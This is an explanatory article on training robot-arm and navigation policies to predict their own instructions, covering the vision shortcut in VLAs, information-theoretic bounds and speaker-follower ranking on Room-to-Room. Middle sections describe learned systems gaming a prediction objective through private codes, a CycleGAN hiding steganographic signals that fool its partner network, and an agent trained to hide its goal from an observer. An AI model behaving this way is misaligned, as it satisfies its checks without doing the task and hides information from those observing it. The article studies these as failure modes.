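# Training robot and navigation policies to predict their own instructions

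## What does it mean to make a policy predict its own instruction?

Instruction prediction is a family of methods for training robots and simulated agents that follow instructions in ordinary language. Such an agent normally receives an instruction and produces actions. Instruction prediction also requires a model to recover the instruction from the agent's actions or from the activity inside its network. Researchers have used the idea in navigation since 2018 and more recently with robot arms. Part of its appeal is that it might fix a common fault, in which an agent guesses its task from the camera image and the wording of the request has little effect.

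In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) produced this fault on purpose. They recorded a robot arm at a table that always held both a tissue bag and a snack bag. In 20 demonstrations the arm put the tissue bag on a plate, filmed by a camera on the left, and in another 20 it put the snack bag on the plate, filmed from the right. They then fine-tuned π0, a strong pretrained robot model, on the recordings and swapped the pairings, for instance by asking for the snack bag while showing the model the table from the left.

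The arm succeeded in only 20% of trials, although it had been trained on both movements and both bags were in view. People who watched the videos scored each trial 1 if the arm clearly tried the wrong task, 0.5 if they could not tell, and 0 if it tried the right one. The average was 0.6. When the researchers added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both cameras, that score fell to 0 and success rose to 75%. This shows that the model could learn to use the words, but the original recordings didn't require it to, because the camera angle was enough to identify the task.

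### Policies and how they learn

π0 is an example of a policy: a learned function that maps what an agent observes, and usually an instruction, to actions. The standard way to train one from demonstrations is behaviour cloning, which means adjusting the network until it reproduces the recorded actions. For agents that choose among a fixed set of actions, Hejna, Abbeel and Pinto (2023), in *Improving Long-Horizon Imitation through Instruction Prediction*, write the loss as

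L_action = −Σ_t log π(a_t | ·)

Here a_t is the demonstrator's action at step t, and the dot stands for the policy's inputs. The loss falls as the policy π gives those actions higher probability. It has no term for language, so if the image alone determines the demonstrator's next action, a network that ignores the instruction can reach the same loss as one that uses it.

Many recent policies for robot arms are vision-language-action models (VLAs). Their builders take a vision-language model, pretrained on images and text, and train it further to turn camera images and an instruction into motor actions. Some VLAs output movements as extra tokens in the model's vocabulary. Others, such as π0, attach a second network (the "action expert") that outputs continuous motion. The builders hope that an understanding of language carries over from pretraining, but the robot data work against this. *APT*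 (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a recording of T frames has T images and T actions but only one sentence, so the language in the data is far less varied than the images and actions.

In vision-and-language navigation (VLN), an agent follows a written route description through a building that it sees in images. *Speaker-Follower Models for Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Fried, Hu and colleagues, 2018) gives a typical description, which begins "Go down the stairs, go slight left at the bottom". It uses the Room-to-Room benchmark, which has 7,189 routes of about ten metres, each with three descriptions that average 29 words. These descriptions are much longer than "put the snack bag on the plate", and an agent can neglect them in a different way, by reaching the destination without following the described route. The usual measure of success checks only where the agent stops,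 so an agent that gets there by luck scores as well as one that took every turn as described.

### When the scene gives the task away

Three simulated benchmarks come up again and again in work on robot arms:

- LIBERO gives a single arm household tasks in four suites, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long.
- RoboCasa simulates everyday kitchen tasks; the version that matters here has a humanoid robot perform 24 pick-and-place tasks.
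- SimplerEnv imitates real laboratory set-ups, so that researchers can test in simulation a policy that learned from real robots.

In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) used all three to test how well a policy performs without language. They trained a standard VLA with the instruction masked, so that it received only the images. The table compares its success rates, in per cent, with those of the same model trained normally.

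| Benchmark | With instructions | Images only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa, 24 tasks | 47.8 | 44.7 |
| LIBERO-Object | 98.8 | 99.6 |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 97.8 | 90.2 |
| LIBERO-Long | 92.0 | 86.0 |
| LIBERO-Goal | 97.4 | 9.8 |
| SimplerEnv | 55.2 | near 0 |

Removing every instruction lowered the score by about three points on RoboCasa, but on LIBERO-Goal the score collapsed to 9.8%. RoboCasa's test scenes closely resemble its training scenes, and the robot can mostly infer the task from what is on the table. The same is true of LIBERO's Spatial, Object and Long suites, where each scene goes with one task. LIBERO-Goal uses the same arrangement of objects for all ten of its tasks, so the robot needs the instruction to determine, for example, whether the bowl belongs in the drawer or on the stove. A policy that did the same task every time would score about 10%.

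Information theory can quantify this. If a scene always comes with the same task, it leaves zero bits of uncertainty about the instruction. With ten equally likely tasks, the uncertainty is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. The conditional mutual information, I(instruction; action | scene), measures how much an observer who has seen the scene can learn about the instruction from the action. It cannot exceed the uncertainty left by the scene, so it is zero in data with one task per scene, however well or badly the policy understands language.

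The RoboCasa results vary around the average. On the six tasks that involve closing a cabinet, drawer or microwave, the images-only model did better than the normal one, 54.0% against 50.3%. On moving an object from a plate to a bowl, it did much worse, 26% against 60%. So some tasks seem to need the instruction, even in a benchmark that looks solvable from images alone.

The SimplerEnv results are harder to interpret. Lian and colleagues trained on two large collections of real-robot recordings, where the images-only model reached an action loss of 0.13 and the normal model reached 0.08. They call these losses comparable, although the first is about 60% higher. In the simulator, the images-only model then failed almost completely. They attribute this to the model's reliance on visual details of the training scenes, such as the lighting, that the simulator does not share. That may well be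 right, but some of the failure could also come from the kind of ambiguity found in LIBERO-Goal, and the experiment does not separate the two causes.

These pilots show that a policy *could* manage without language on many tasks, but not that a policy trained with language neglects it. An instruction swap tests this directly by keeping the scene fixed, changing the instruction to another feasible one, and checking whether the behaviour changes to match. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports this test on VLAs trained on LIBERO. OpenVLA-OFT completed the requested task in 0.4% of trials and the old training task in 78.6%. For π0.5, the successor to π0, the figures were 13.2% and 60.9%.

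Some of the new tasks involved unfamiliar objects, so part of the low success may be due to lack of skill, but that doesn't explain why the arm so often carried out the old task instead. When Fang and colleagues removed the object needed for the old task in one suite, without changing the new instructions, average success doubled from 20% to 40%. Nonsense also works about as well as a real instruction. In a test from *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a model given a random string of letters still went to fetch the salad dressing. Inferring the task from the scene alone and ignoring the instruction is known as the vision shortcut.

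### Asking for the instruction back

One response is to collect better data, with several tasks in every scene. Lian and colleagues themselves call this the fundamental solution, but re-recording what already exists is expensive. The alternative is to change what training rewards. An instruction-prediction objective is a training loss, reward or scoring rule that an agent satisfies better the more accurately a model can recover the instruction from its behaviour or internal state. In its simplest form it is one more term in the loss:

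L = L_action − λ log q(instruction | x)

The predictor q assigns a probability to the correct instruction given some input x, and λ sets the weight of this prediction relative to copying the demonstrator. Methods differ in what x is, which model makes the prediction, and how the score is used.

The choice of x, the predictor's input, probably matters most. Hejna and colleagues let the predictor read the scene, as encoded by the policy's own network, and had agents in simple simulated worlds predict step-by-step instructions that they never received as input. Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Vision-Language Navigation with Self-Supervised Auxiliary Reasoning Tasks*, gave the predictor the navigator's hidden states, which are the network's running memory of the route. Li, Jangir and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Reconstruction*, gave it action codes, which are compressed symbols for short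 stretches of arm movement. Fried and colleagues used the whole route, including everything the agent saw and did. These inputs put very different pressure on behaviour. For example, a predictor that sees an unambiguous scene can name the task before the agent has moved.

Zhu and colleagues built the predictor into the policy and trained the two together, so the predictor's errors also update the layers that choose actions. Fried and colleagues instead trained a separate model, called a speaker, that turns a route into an instruction, while the follower turns an instruction into a route. Such a speaker can evaluate only the route because it has no access to the follower's internal state.

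The prediction can be used in several ways. Zhu and colleagues use it as a training loss for their navigator. *Reinforced Cross-Modal Matching and Self-Supervised Imitation Learning for Vision-Language Navigation* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2018) uses it as a reward. A pretrained critic estimates how probable the original instruction is given the route the navigator took, and the reward is higher when that probability is higher. Fried and colleagues used their speaker to write instructions for new routes, which gave the follower more training data. They also used the speaker at test time to help choose among up to 40 candidate routes proposed by the follower, based mostly on how probable the instruction is given each route. This can improve results without changing the follower.

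LangForce, which Lian and colleagues propose after their pilot experiments, is a method of the same kind. Its loss trains internal action features to carry information about the instruction beyond what the scene supplies.

### A goal, or only a record of one

All these objectives require the instruction to be recoverable, which turns out to be easy to achieve. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) used probes, small classifiers trained to read a piece of information from a model's internal activations. In every language-capable VLA it examined, a probe on the late layers identified the category of prompt with over 99% accuracy, although the robots' behaviour stayed largely the same whatever the prompt. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) similarly reports that probes could still find the instructed target inside the policies, while the words of the instruction contributed relatively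 little to the actions. It measured that contribution through attention, which is an indirect guide to cause and effect. Still, both results suggest that ordinary training already makes the instruction recoverable from models that hardly act on it, so an objective that requires only recoverability might change very little.

*Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) borrows the terms "observable" and "controllable" from control theory. A feature is observable if someone can read it from the network's internal state, and controllable if someone can change behaviour by changing it. The central question about instruction prediction is whether it gives the policy an internal goal that steers its actions, or only a representation from which the instruction can be read.

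Here, a goal variable is an internal state that represents the instructed goal and whose value determines which goal the policy pursues. In the experiment with the two bags, it would represent either the tissue bag or the snack bag. Switching its value would send the arm to the other bag, with either camera and wherever that bag lay.

The last condition rules out a subtler failure, in which the instruction affects the movement by selecting a remembered location. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) describes policies that respond to the name of the requested object by reaching for where that object stood during training, even when something else is now there.

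## What can an instruction-prediction loss force a policy to do, and what can it not?

A hypothetical robot arm sits at a table with a cup on its left and a bowl on its right. People give it only two instructions, "fetch the cup" and "fetch the bowl". This is about the simplest setting in which language matters, but it is enough to work out what an instruction-prediction objective can do to a policy.

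### What the action can reveal

Let S be the scene, L the instruction and A the arm's action. Someone who sees the table but hasn't heard the instruction is unsure which one the arm received. Entropy measures this uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss:

H(L | S) = −Σ p(l | s) log₂ p(l | s)

The sum runs over the possible instructions l, and if there are several scenes, the result is averaged over the scenes. If people ask for the cup and the bowl equally often, an observer who sees only the scene has 1 bit of uncertainty about the instruction. If they ask for the cup 95% of the time, the uncertainty falls to 0.95 × 0.07 + 0.05 × 4.32, or about 0.29 bits, because an observer who guesses the cup will usually be right.

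Then the arm moves, and the observer may learn something. The conditional mutual information compares how often an instruction and an action occur together with how often they would coincide by chance:

I(L; A | S) = E[ log₂ ( p(l, a | s) / (p(l | s) p(a | s)) ) ]

Here E is an average over scenes, instructions and actions. Since p(l, a | s) equals p(l | a, s) p(a | s), the factor p(a | s) cancels, leaving E[log₂ p(l | a, s)] − E[log₂ p(l | s)]. Each of these averages is an entropy with its sign reversed, so

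I(L; A | S) = H(L | S) − H(L | A, S)

The information a policy conveys about its instruction is the uncertainty before the arm moves minus the uncertainty afterwards. The uncertainty afterwards can't be negative, so a policy can convey at most the initial uncertainty, which is 1 bit on the evenly split table and 0.29 bits on the lopsided one.

The table shows how five policies would do. One always fetches the cup but squeezes it harder when told to fetch the bowl.

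| Policy | Success, 50/50 | Bits, 50/50 | Success, 95/5 | Bits, 95/5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetches the requested object | 100% | 1.00 | 100% | 0.29 |
| Fetches the requested object 90% of the time | 90% | 0.53 | 90% | 0.12 |
| Always fetches the cup | 50% | 0 | 95% | 0 |
| Always fetches the other object | 0% | 1.00 | 0% | 0.29 |
| Always fetches the cup, squeezes harder for "bowl" | 50% | 1.00 | 95% | 0.29 |

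On the lopsided table, an arm that ignores the instruction succeeds more often than one that follows it nine times out of ten. Behaviour cloning has a similar problem. The same information also equals H(A | S) − H(A | L, S), as splitting p(l, a | s) the other way round shows. This is the best action loss a policy can reach from the scene alone, minus the best it can reach with the instruction as well. Xu, Zhu and colleagues use this in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) to show that if the scene leaves at most ε of uncertainty about the instruction, a policy that sees only images can get within ε of the best possible loss. On the lopsided table, if demonstrators always follow the instruction, ignoring it raises the best achievable loss by 0.29 bits per choice.

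The inequality doesn't quite establish Xu and colleagues' conclusion that training will end at the image-only policy because it is simpler. Training can still reduce a gap of 0.29 bits, most of which comes from the one trial in twenty where the demonstrator fetches the bowl and the image-only policy has a loss of 4.3 bits. Whether a network learns from those trials probably depends on how much other error the same loss contains.

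The identity also implies that using the instruction can already lower a policy's behaviour-cloning loss by exactly as many bits as an ideal predictor could gain about the instruction from watching the demonstrator. An extra prediction loss therefore adds no information that the data lacked, but it can change how much the instruction counts in training. A real arm's action loss covers many joints and time steps, so a fraction of a bit about *which* object to fetch can get lost among errors about how to move. A separate term with its own weight λ could prevent this.

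### A learned predictor in place of the true probability

To compute p(l | a, s) exactly, one would have to know how often the policy takes each action under each instruction in each scene. That is easy for a cup and a bowl but hopeless for camera images and free-form sentences. Barber and Agakov, in *The IM Algorithm* (2003), replace the true probability with a learned model q. Their argument uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is never negative:

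Σ p(l | a, s) log₂ ( p(l | a, s) / q(l | a, s) ) ≥ 0

The average of log₂ q therefore can't exceed the average of log₂ p, and putting q into the identity can only lower the result:

I(L; A | S) ≥ H(L | S) + E[ log₂ q(l | a, s) ]

Barber and Agakov derive this without a scene, but the same proof holds when every term is conditioned on s. If the scenes and instructions come from a fixed dataset, H(L | S) is a constant, so training can raise only the average log-probability that q gives to the correct instruction. Minimizing the prediction term in the general loss, −λ log q(instruction | x), does this when x is the scene and the action.

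If the arm obeys 90% of the time and its two instructions are equally likely, a predictor that names the fetched object with 90% confidence has an average log-probability of −0.47 bits. The bound is then 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, which is the true value. A predictor with 99% confidence is still wrong one time in ten, and its overconfidence lowers the bound to 0.32 bits. One that always answers 50/50 gives a bound of zero. A poor predictor can understate the information but not overstate it, at least on data it hasn't memorised, so the bound is fairly safe to maximise.

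The algorithm alternates between two steps. First it holds the predictor fixed and adjusts the source of the signal to make the signal easier to decode. Then it holds the source fixed and improves the predictor. Barber and Agakov tried this on small coding problems, such as compressing 196-pixel images of handwritten ones and eights into seven on-off outputs. For an instruction-following robot, the source is the policy and the signal is its behaviour.

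### Codes that start without a meaning

*InfoGAN* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2016) applied the bound to a problem that closely resembles the vision shortcut. Its image generator receives random noise and a separate code, for instance one of ten categories. Ordinary training leaves the generator free to ignore the code and make varied images from the noise alone. *InfoGAN* added a network that predicts the code from the finished image, and trained the generator to make that prediction easy. On handwritten digits, the bound quickly reached its cap of about 3.3 bits, the entropy of ten equally likely codes. A generator trained the ordinary way conveyed little information about the code.

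The objective can make a network use an input that it would otherwise neglect. Each code came to produce mostly one digit, although nothing in training specified which digit each code should produce, or that codes should stand for digits at all. The researchers had to match codes to digits afterwards, and the codes then classified digits with a 5% error rate. Any other assignment of codes to digits would have scored just as highly under the objective.

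Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016), in *Variational Intrinsic Control*, applied the bound to agents that act. The agent receives an "option" Ω, at first just an arbitrary label, and acts until it stops. A predictor then infers the label from the starting state s₀ and the final state s_f, and the agent's reward is

r = log q(Ω | s₀, s_f) − log p(Ω | s₀)

*Learning more skills through optimistic exploration* (2021) explains that, with N equally likely options, subtracting log p makes the reward zero if the predictor guesses uniformly and log N if it is always right. In a grid world where random pushes disturbed a fifth of the agent's steps, the agent learned 30 options that ended in different places.

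*Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) gave the predictor each state along the way. Without any task reward, the simulated robots learned to run forwards and backwards, hop and do flips. Later work such as *VendiRL* (2025) describes the same kind of objective as a standard way to learn skills.

Eysenbach and colleagues wanted the predictor to identify a skill from states and not from actions, because an observer can't tell how hard an arm grips a cup if the cup doesn't move. With Z as the skill label, they maximise

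I(S; Z) + H(A | S) − I(A; Z | S)

The last term penalises any information about the skill that actions carry beyond what the state shows. Robot methods that maximise I(L; A | S) therefore reward a quantity that looks just like the one Eysenbach and colleagues subtract. The two differ slightly because S in their formula includes the states the agent brings about, so an agent still gets credit for moving the cup. The distinction matters for the arm that squeezes the cup harder, because its squeeze would earn full credit from a predictor given forces but none from a predictor given only the cup's final position.

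According to *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), predicting the skill from every state discourages two skills from visiting the same state by default. This is awkward for instructions like "fetch the cup" and "wash the cup", which should begin in the same way. But skills can still share some states. When Eysenbach and colleagues started an agent in a narrow hallway, its skills shared the hallway and separated in the room beyond.

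### Goals that already have a meaning

A skill label can come to mean anything, but "fetch the bowl" already means something. Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, studied a case closer to this. One agent, Alice, knows which of two goals earns a reward, while a second agent, Bob, has to infer it by watching her. Alice maximises

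E[r] + β I(A; G | S)

where r is the task reward and G the goal. A positive β encourages her to reveal the goal through her actions, and a negative β encourages her to hide it.

Strouse and colleagues maximise the same kind of information as the robot methods, but they chose not to use a learned predictor because it would have committed them to a particular model of the observer. They compute the information from the policy itself, as the Kullback-Leibler divergence between Alice's action probabilities given the goal and her probabilities averaged over all goals. On the lopsided table, an obedient arm fetches the cup with an average probability of 0.95. The instruction "fetch the cup" raises this to 1, a divergence of log₂(1/0.95), or 0.07 bits. "Fetch the bowl" raises the probability of fetching the bowl from 0.05 to 1, a divergence of 4.32 bits. The weighted average is 0.29 bits, as before,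 and about three quarters of it comes from the rare instruction.

The first experiment used a five-by-five grid with a goal in each top corner. With a positive β, Alice mostly moved sideways towards her goal from the first step. With a negative β, she went straight up as far as she could before turning, which was just as quick. Bob took about 30% longer to reach the goal when Alice had learned to hide it. In a second game, she could take a detour to fetch a master key that fitted both doors. With a strong enough incentive to hide her goal, she learned to do so in about half of the training runs.

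This is good evidence that an information term can change behaviour. It can determine which of several equally rewarding routes an agent takes, and it can sometimes outweigh part of the task reward. But Alice's objective also gave her +1 for reaching the correct corner and −1 for the wrong one. Without those rewards, she could have signalled each goal just as clearly by walking to the opposite corner.

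### Scoring well without following the instruction

Most instruction-prediction methods train a neural network on recordings and differ from Alice's game in important ways. The prediction loss can fall in four ways while the arm still fails to follow instructions.

A predictor can sometimes guess the instruction from the scene alone. On the lopsided table, a predictor that ignores the arm and always gives the cup a probability of 95% has an average loss of only 0.29 bits. High prediction accuracy is therefore weak evidence about behaviour unless we also know how well a predictor could do without the action as input.

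The remedy is to subtract a scene-only baseline, making the score log q(l | a, s) − log q₀(l | s). Here q predicts the instruction l from the action a and the scene s, while q₀ uses only the scene. A predictor can then average above zero only if the action helps it predict the instruction. LangForce (Lian et al.) centers on a likelihood ratio of this kind.

Subtracting a baseline q₀, which predicts the instruction from the scene alone, gives a better measure of how much the policy's behaviour reveals about the instruction. When scenes come from a fixed dataset, this can't change which behaviour scores best, because q₀ doesn't depend on what the policy does. It can reduce noise in reinforcement learning, where a scene that makes the instruction obvious would otherwise produce a high reward whatever the arm did. The baseline should use the scene as it was *before* the arm moved. An image of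 the gripper halfway to the bowl already reveals the instruction, so subtracting that information would cancel the evidence the objective should reward.

Some methods let the predictor read the policy's hidden state, as Zhu and colleagues did with their navigator. If the policy received the instruction as an input, it could copy the instruction into that state, for example as a number that is 1 for "bowl" and 0 for "cup". The predictor could then score perfectly even if the layers that move the arm never used that number.

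The mathematics offers no help here. If h is the hidden state and the instruction can affect the action only through it, then

I(L; A | S) ≤ I(L; h | S)

because processing a signal can't add information to it. Training raises the right-hand side, which is only an upper limit on the information in the behaviour. A clearer encoding of the instruction might still be easier for later layers to use, but nothing in the loss requires them to use it. The direct remedy is to restrict what the predictor sees, either to the behaviour itself or to internal features that had no access to the instruction.

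**Learning only from recordings.** Suppose the predictor reads the scene and the *demonstrator's* recorded action. This rules out copying, but the loss no longer depends on the policy's actions. The predictor learns that a reach to the right means "bowl", but this doesn't change how the arm moves. Only the predictor-improving step of Barber and Agakov's alternation remains, because the recorded actions are fixed. If the predictor shares layers with the policy, the loss may improve the shared features, but it doesn't directly train the policy to choose between the cup and the bowl. To train that choice directly, the predictor has to score the policy's own actions, and the score has to reach the policy as a reward or a gradient.

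A policy's actions can fully reveal the instruction and still fail the task, because mutual information doesn't depend on what the actions mean. On the evenly split table, an arm that always fetches the wrong object conveys the full 1 bit but never succeeds. If the predictor trains together with the policy, it learns that fetching the cup means "bowl", and its loss falls to zero.

### Private codes

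A less blatant version of this is a private code, a pattern in the behaviour that lets a paired model recover the instruction without the behaviour carrying it out. The arm that squeezes the cup harder uses such a code. This arm would be hard to catch on the lopsided table, because it succeeds 95% of the time and conveys as much information as any policy could, even though it never fetches the bowl.

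*CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) documents such codes in a different kind of system, a pair of networks that translate aerial photographs into maps and back. Training required the second network to reconstruct the original photograph from the map, much as an instruction-prediction objective requires the instruction to be recoverable. Additional networks checked that the maps looked like real maps.

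The reconstructions were suspiciously good. On one white roof, a pattern of black dots was reproduced exactly, although the map showed that area as plain grey. The first network had hidden the details in the map as a faint, fine-grained pattern that people couldn't see. Adding noise of about three brightness levels out of 256 damaged the reconstruction nearly as much as any amount of noise could, and saving the map as a compressed JPEG destroyed it.

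Chu and colleagues attribute the hiding to a mismatch in information. Many photographs correspond to the same map, so a map with no hidden signal can't contain enough information to restore the original photograph. Instructions and actions can have the same mismatch. Suppose people say "fetch" half the time and "bring me" the other half. On the evenly split table, the observer then faces 2 bits of uncertainty. Fetching the right object resolves one bit. The other concerns only the wording, which the arm can reveal only through an irrelevant difference in how it moves, such as a harder squeeze for "bring me". An objective that scores prediction of the exact sentence rewards such differences.

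Language can drift into a private code. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) took two agents that could already translate, one from French to English and the other from that English to German, and trained them together on the quality of the German alone. On BLEU, which scores overlap with a reference translation from 0 to 100, the German rose from 16.30 to 24.51, while the intermediate English fell from 27.18 to 12.38.

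In one trained model, "punk" had come to mean "child". It appeared in 15 of the 35 sentences whose reference translation contained "child", and the second agent still produced the German word for child. Damaging the English improved the German rather little. When Lee and colleagues left the first agent's English alone and trained only the second agent, the German already scored 22.37.

Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, tested such codes on people. A speaker network described one of two similar pictures, and a listener network had to pick the right one. When the two networks learned together from scratch, the listener was right 98% of the time, but people who read the same messages were right 50% of the time, which is chance.

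A speaker can build a private code even out of true English sentences. In another experiment, the speaker could only choose among captions that people had written for the correct picture. It once chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures, and the listener still picked the right one. When only the speaker's choice of caption was trained, the listener scored 88% and people scored 92%. When both agents' vision networks were trained too, the listener's score rose to 96% and people's fell to 88%.

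None of these experiments used a robot, and a gripper's movements leave less room to hide a message than an image or a sentence does. But movements can still vary in ways the task doesn't depend on, for instance in timing or force, so the possibility that a policy could hide a message in them seems worth taking seriously.

### Tying the code to its meaning

One remedy is to freeze the predictor, because the policy can't establish a private code with a predictor that no longer learns. The predictor trained only on recordings can fill this role. Once it has learned from recordings of people that a reach to the right means "bowl", it can score the policy's own actions by that standard and give a low score to an arm that fetches the wrong object. SALT, a method for robot arms, also uses a frozen predictor.

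Freezing the listener helps, but not completely. Lazaridou and colleagues retrained several speakers with a fixed listener that had learned from informative human captions. For a speaker that chose among the outputs of a frozen captioning model, human accuracy rose from 81% to 86%. But the fixed listener scored 93%, so the speaker had still found some signals that worked on the listener and not on people. For another speaker, whose captioning network kept changing during training, human accuracy fell from 71% to 68%.

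Chu and colleagues found a more extreme weakness. They could make their trained network output any photograph they chose by adding a faint pattern to almost any map. That network was unusually easy to fool because it had learned alongside its partner, so the result may not carry over to a predictor trained independently. A policy trained using the predictor's gradients might still find small movements that fool it. A frozen predictor is also limited by its training data. If that data came from the lopsided table, the predictor may have learned to answer "cup" whatever the arm does.

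Keeping an imitation loss beside the prediction loss helps for a different reason. The demonstrations pair "bowl" with fetching the bowl, so a policy that reverses the two objects incurs a large action loss. With evenly split data, so does an arm that always fetches the cup and signals by squeezing. On the lopsided table, that arm incurs only 0.29 bits for the wrong choices plus a small penalty for the unusual squeeze. So the imitation loss is weakest in the kind of data that produces the vision shortcut. CycleGAN had a comparable safeguard in its check for realistic maps, but the hidden pattern was faint enough to pass.

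Lee and colleagues found that two constraints worked better than one. Rewarding the first agent for fluent English, as measured by a language model trained on general text, brought the English score back up from 12.38 to 21.63. Adding a reward for English that matched a picture of the scene raised the English score to 23.65 and also improved the German score, to 27.87. Fluency alone doesn't determine what a sentence means. A robot's movements can likewise look natural without being what somebody asked for, so an independent check on which object moved would probably help. Random noise in the actions may also help, since it obscures small signals. Eysenbach and colleagues train skills to be as random as possible while remaining distinguishable, which pushes the skills further apart.

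### What the data have to contain

Changing the predictor cannot raise the cap that the scene imposes. *CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tries to raise it by changing the data. At selected moments in a robot's recordings, a vision-language model proposes other instructions the robot could have followed, each paired with a simple "atomic" command such as "turn left". A separate low-level policy generates the movement for each command, so one scene ends up with several instructions, each with a matching action.

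Their lemma gives a reason to expect this to work. Let C be the atomic command that one can read off from an action. C can't carry more information about the instruction than the action it comes from, so

I(A; L | S) ≥ H(C | S) − H(C | L, S)

H(C | S) grows when the same scene is paired with more varied commands. H(C | L, S) shrinks when each instruction is reliably paired with one command. On the lopsided table, C is either "reach left" or "reach right", and the bound is 0.29 bits. Adding enough "fetch the bowl" examples, all paired with "reach right", raises the bound to 1 bit. If half of the bowl examples were mistakenly paired with "reach left", the bound would be only 0.31 bits.

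The lemma shows, as the cap H(L | S) does not, that the data need to contain different *actions* in the same scene, with instructions that distinguish them. Adding ten new sentences for the same reach towards the cup raises H(L | S) but leaves H(C | S) unchanged. Mutual information also doesn't depend on what the instructions mean, so the lemma's bound would be just as high if the vision-language model consistently called the cup a bowl.

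Glossop and colleagues call the connection between these quantities and their method heuristic, and a high bound for the data doesn't guarantee that a network will learn the dependence. In their navigation tests, with 27 prompts in three real environments, the extra data doubled the success rate of a policy trained by ordinary imitation, without an instruction-prediction term.

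## How does a separate speaker model help a navigating agent?

Most research on speakers uses Room-to-Room (R2R), which is set in real buildings photographed as panoramas from many fixed positions. Each move takes the agent to a neighbouring position. Researchers train on 61 buildings and hold others back, including 18 for the final test, so an agent can't succeed by remembering where the rooms are.

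An attempt succeeds if the agent stops within three metres of the destination. In the test buildings people succeed 86% of the time, and an agent that takes five steps in a random direction succeeds 13% of the time. Because this measure ignores how far the agent walked, researchers also report success weighted by path length (SPL):

SPL = (1/N) Σ_i S_i · ℓ_i / max(p_i, ℓ_i)

For attempt i, S_i is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, ℓ_i is the shortest distance from the start to the destination, and p_i is the distance the agent walked. An agent that walks 20 metres to a destination 10 metres away scores 0.5. SPL doesn't compare the agent's path with the description. But the routes described in R2R are shortest paths, so a direct walk to the destination usually follows the described route, even if the agent didn't use the description.

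### Generating instructions for new routes

Fried and colleagues trained the follower and the speaker on the same human descriptions. The follower gives P_F(r | d), the probability of a route r given a description d, and the speaker gives P_S(d | r). The speaker reads the views and actions along a route and outputs a description word by word, and its training loss is

L_speaker = −Σ_k log P_S(w_k | w_1, …, w_{k−1}, r)

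where w_k is the k-th word that a person wrote. The speaker learns only from people and never from the follower, so the two have no opportunity to develop a private code.

The trained speaker then described 178,000 new routes through the training buildings. The follower trained on these and the human descriptions for 50,000 steps. Because the generated text was noisy, it then trained on the human descriptions alone for another 20,000. Success in unseen buildings rose from 19.9% to 22.8% with a quarter of the new data and to 24.6% with all of it. Throughout training, the follower kept its usual task of predicting the route from the description.

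### Ranking candidate routes

The speaker can also help after training. A follower that commits to one step at a time may take a wrong turn before it reaches the landmark that would have settled the question. Fried and colleagues instead have the follower search. The search repeatedly extends the most probable unfinished route and keeps only the best way of reaching each position and heading. It stops at 40 finished routes, or earlier if it runs out. The agent then takes the route with the highest score:

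score(r) = P_S(d | r)^λ · P_F(r | d)^(1−λ)

With λ = 0, the agent picks the route to which the follower assigns the highest probability. With λ = 1, it picks the route for which the speaker assigns the description the highest probability. By Bayes' rule, this is the most probable route given the description if all routes are equally likely beforehand. The best results came from λ = 0.95.

One of their examples begins "Walk past hall table. Walk into bedroom. Make left at table clock". The hall leads to two bedrooms, and without ranking the agent entered the left-hand one, which has no table clock. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the follower gives the left-hand route a probability of 0.6 and the right-hand route 0.3. The right-hand route passes a clock, so suppose the speaker finds the description 20 times more probable for that route. The right-hand score divided by the left-hand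 score is then

20^0.95 × (0.3 / 0.6)^0.05 ≈ 17.2 × 0.966 ≈ 16.6

and the agent goes right, against the follower's first choice.

The exponents make the speaker very hard to outweigh. Since 0.95 is 19 times 0.05, the follower would have to favour the left-hand room by 20^19 to 1 to reverse this result. If the speaker favoured the right-hand room by only 10%, the follower would have to favour the left-hand room by a little over 6 to 1. Fried and colleagues found that the speaker's score alone worked nearly as well as the mixture, so the follower probably helps mainly by providing the shortlist.

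Ranking the candidates doesn't require a scene-only baseline. The instruction and starting point are the same for every candidate, so dividing by the baseline would scale all the scores by the same factor and leave their order unchanged.

Augmentation changes the data the follower learns from, and ranking changes which route the agent takes. Neither adds a loss that requires the instruction to be recoverable from the follower's internal state. With ranking, the combined system may choose the bedroom with the clock even though the follower on its own would still walk into the other bedroom.

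### What each part contributed

The system had a third new component, the panoramic action space. Earlier agents saw only what was in front of them and turned in steps of 30 degrees. With the panoramic version, an agent sees the full circle and moves straight to a neighbouring position. Fried and colleagues tested every combination of the three, with these success rates in per cent:

| Augmentation | Ranking | Panoramic actions | Seen buildings | Unseen buildings |
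|---|---|---|---|---|
| | | | 40.3 | 19.9 |
| yes | | | 46.8 | 24.6 |
| | yes | | 51.5 | 34.5 |
| | | yes | 52.1 | 31.2 |
| yes | yes | | 57.2 | 39.3 |
| yes | | yes | 66.4 | 35.5 |
| | yes | yes | 63.3 | 49.5 |
| yes | yes | yes | 70.1 | 54.6 |

In unseen buildings, augmentation adds 4 to 5 points regardless of the agent's other components, and ranking adds 15 to 19. In the training buildings, augmentation adds 14 points to the panoramic agent, and ranking then adds only 4 more.

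The ranking figures overstate the speaker's contribution, because those agents also search. With augmentation and panoramic actions, an agent that takes one step at a time succeeds in 35.5% of unseen cases. Searching and then choosing by the follower's own probability raises this to 43.7%, and including the speaker in the choice raises it to 54.6%. The speaker therefore accounts for about 11 points of the 19-point gain. Five candidates are enough for most of the benefit, giving 50.3%.

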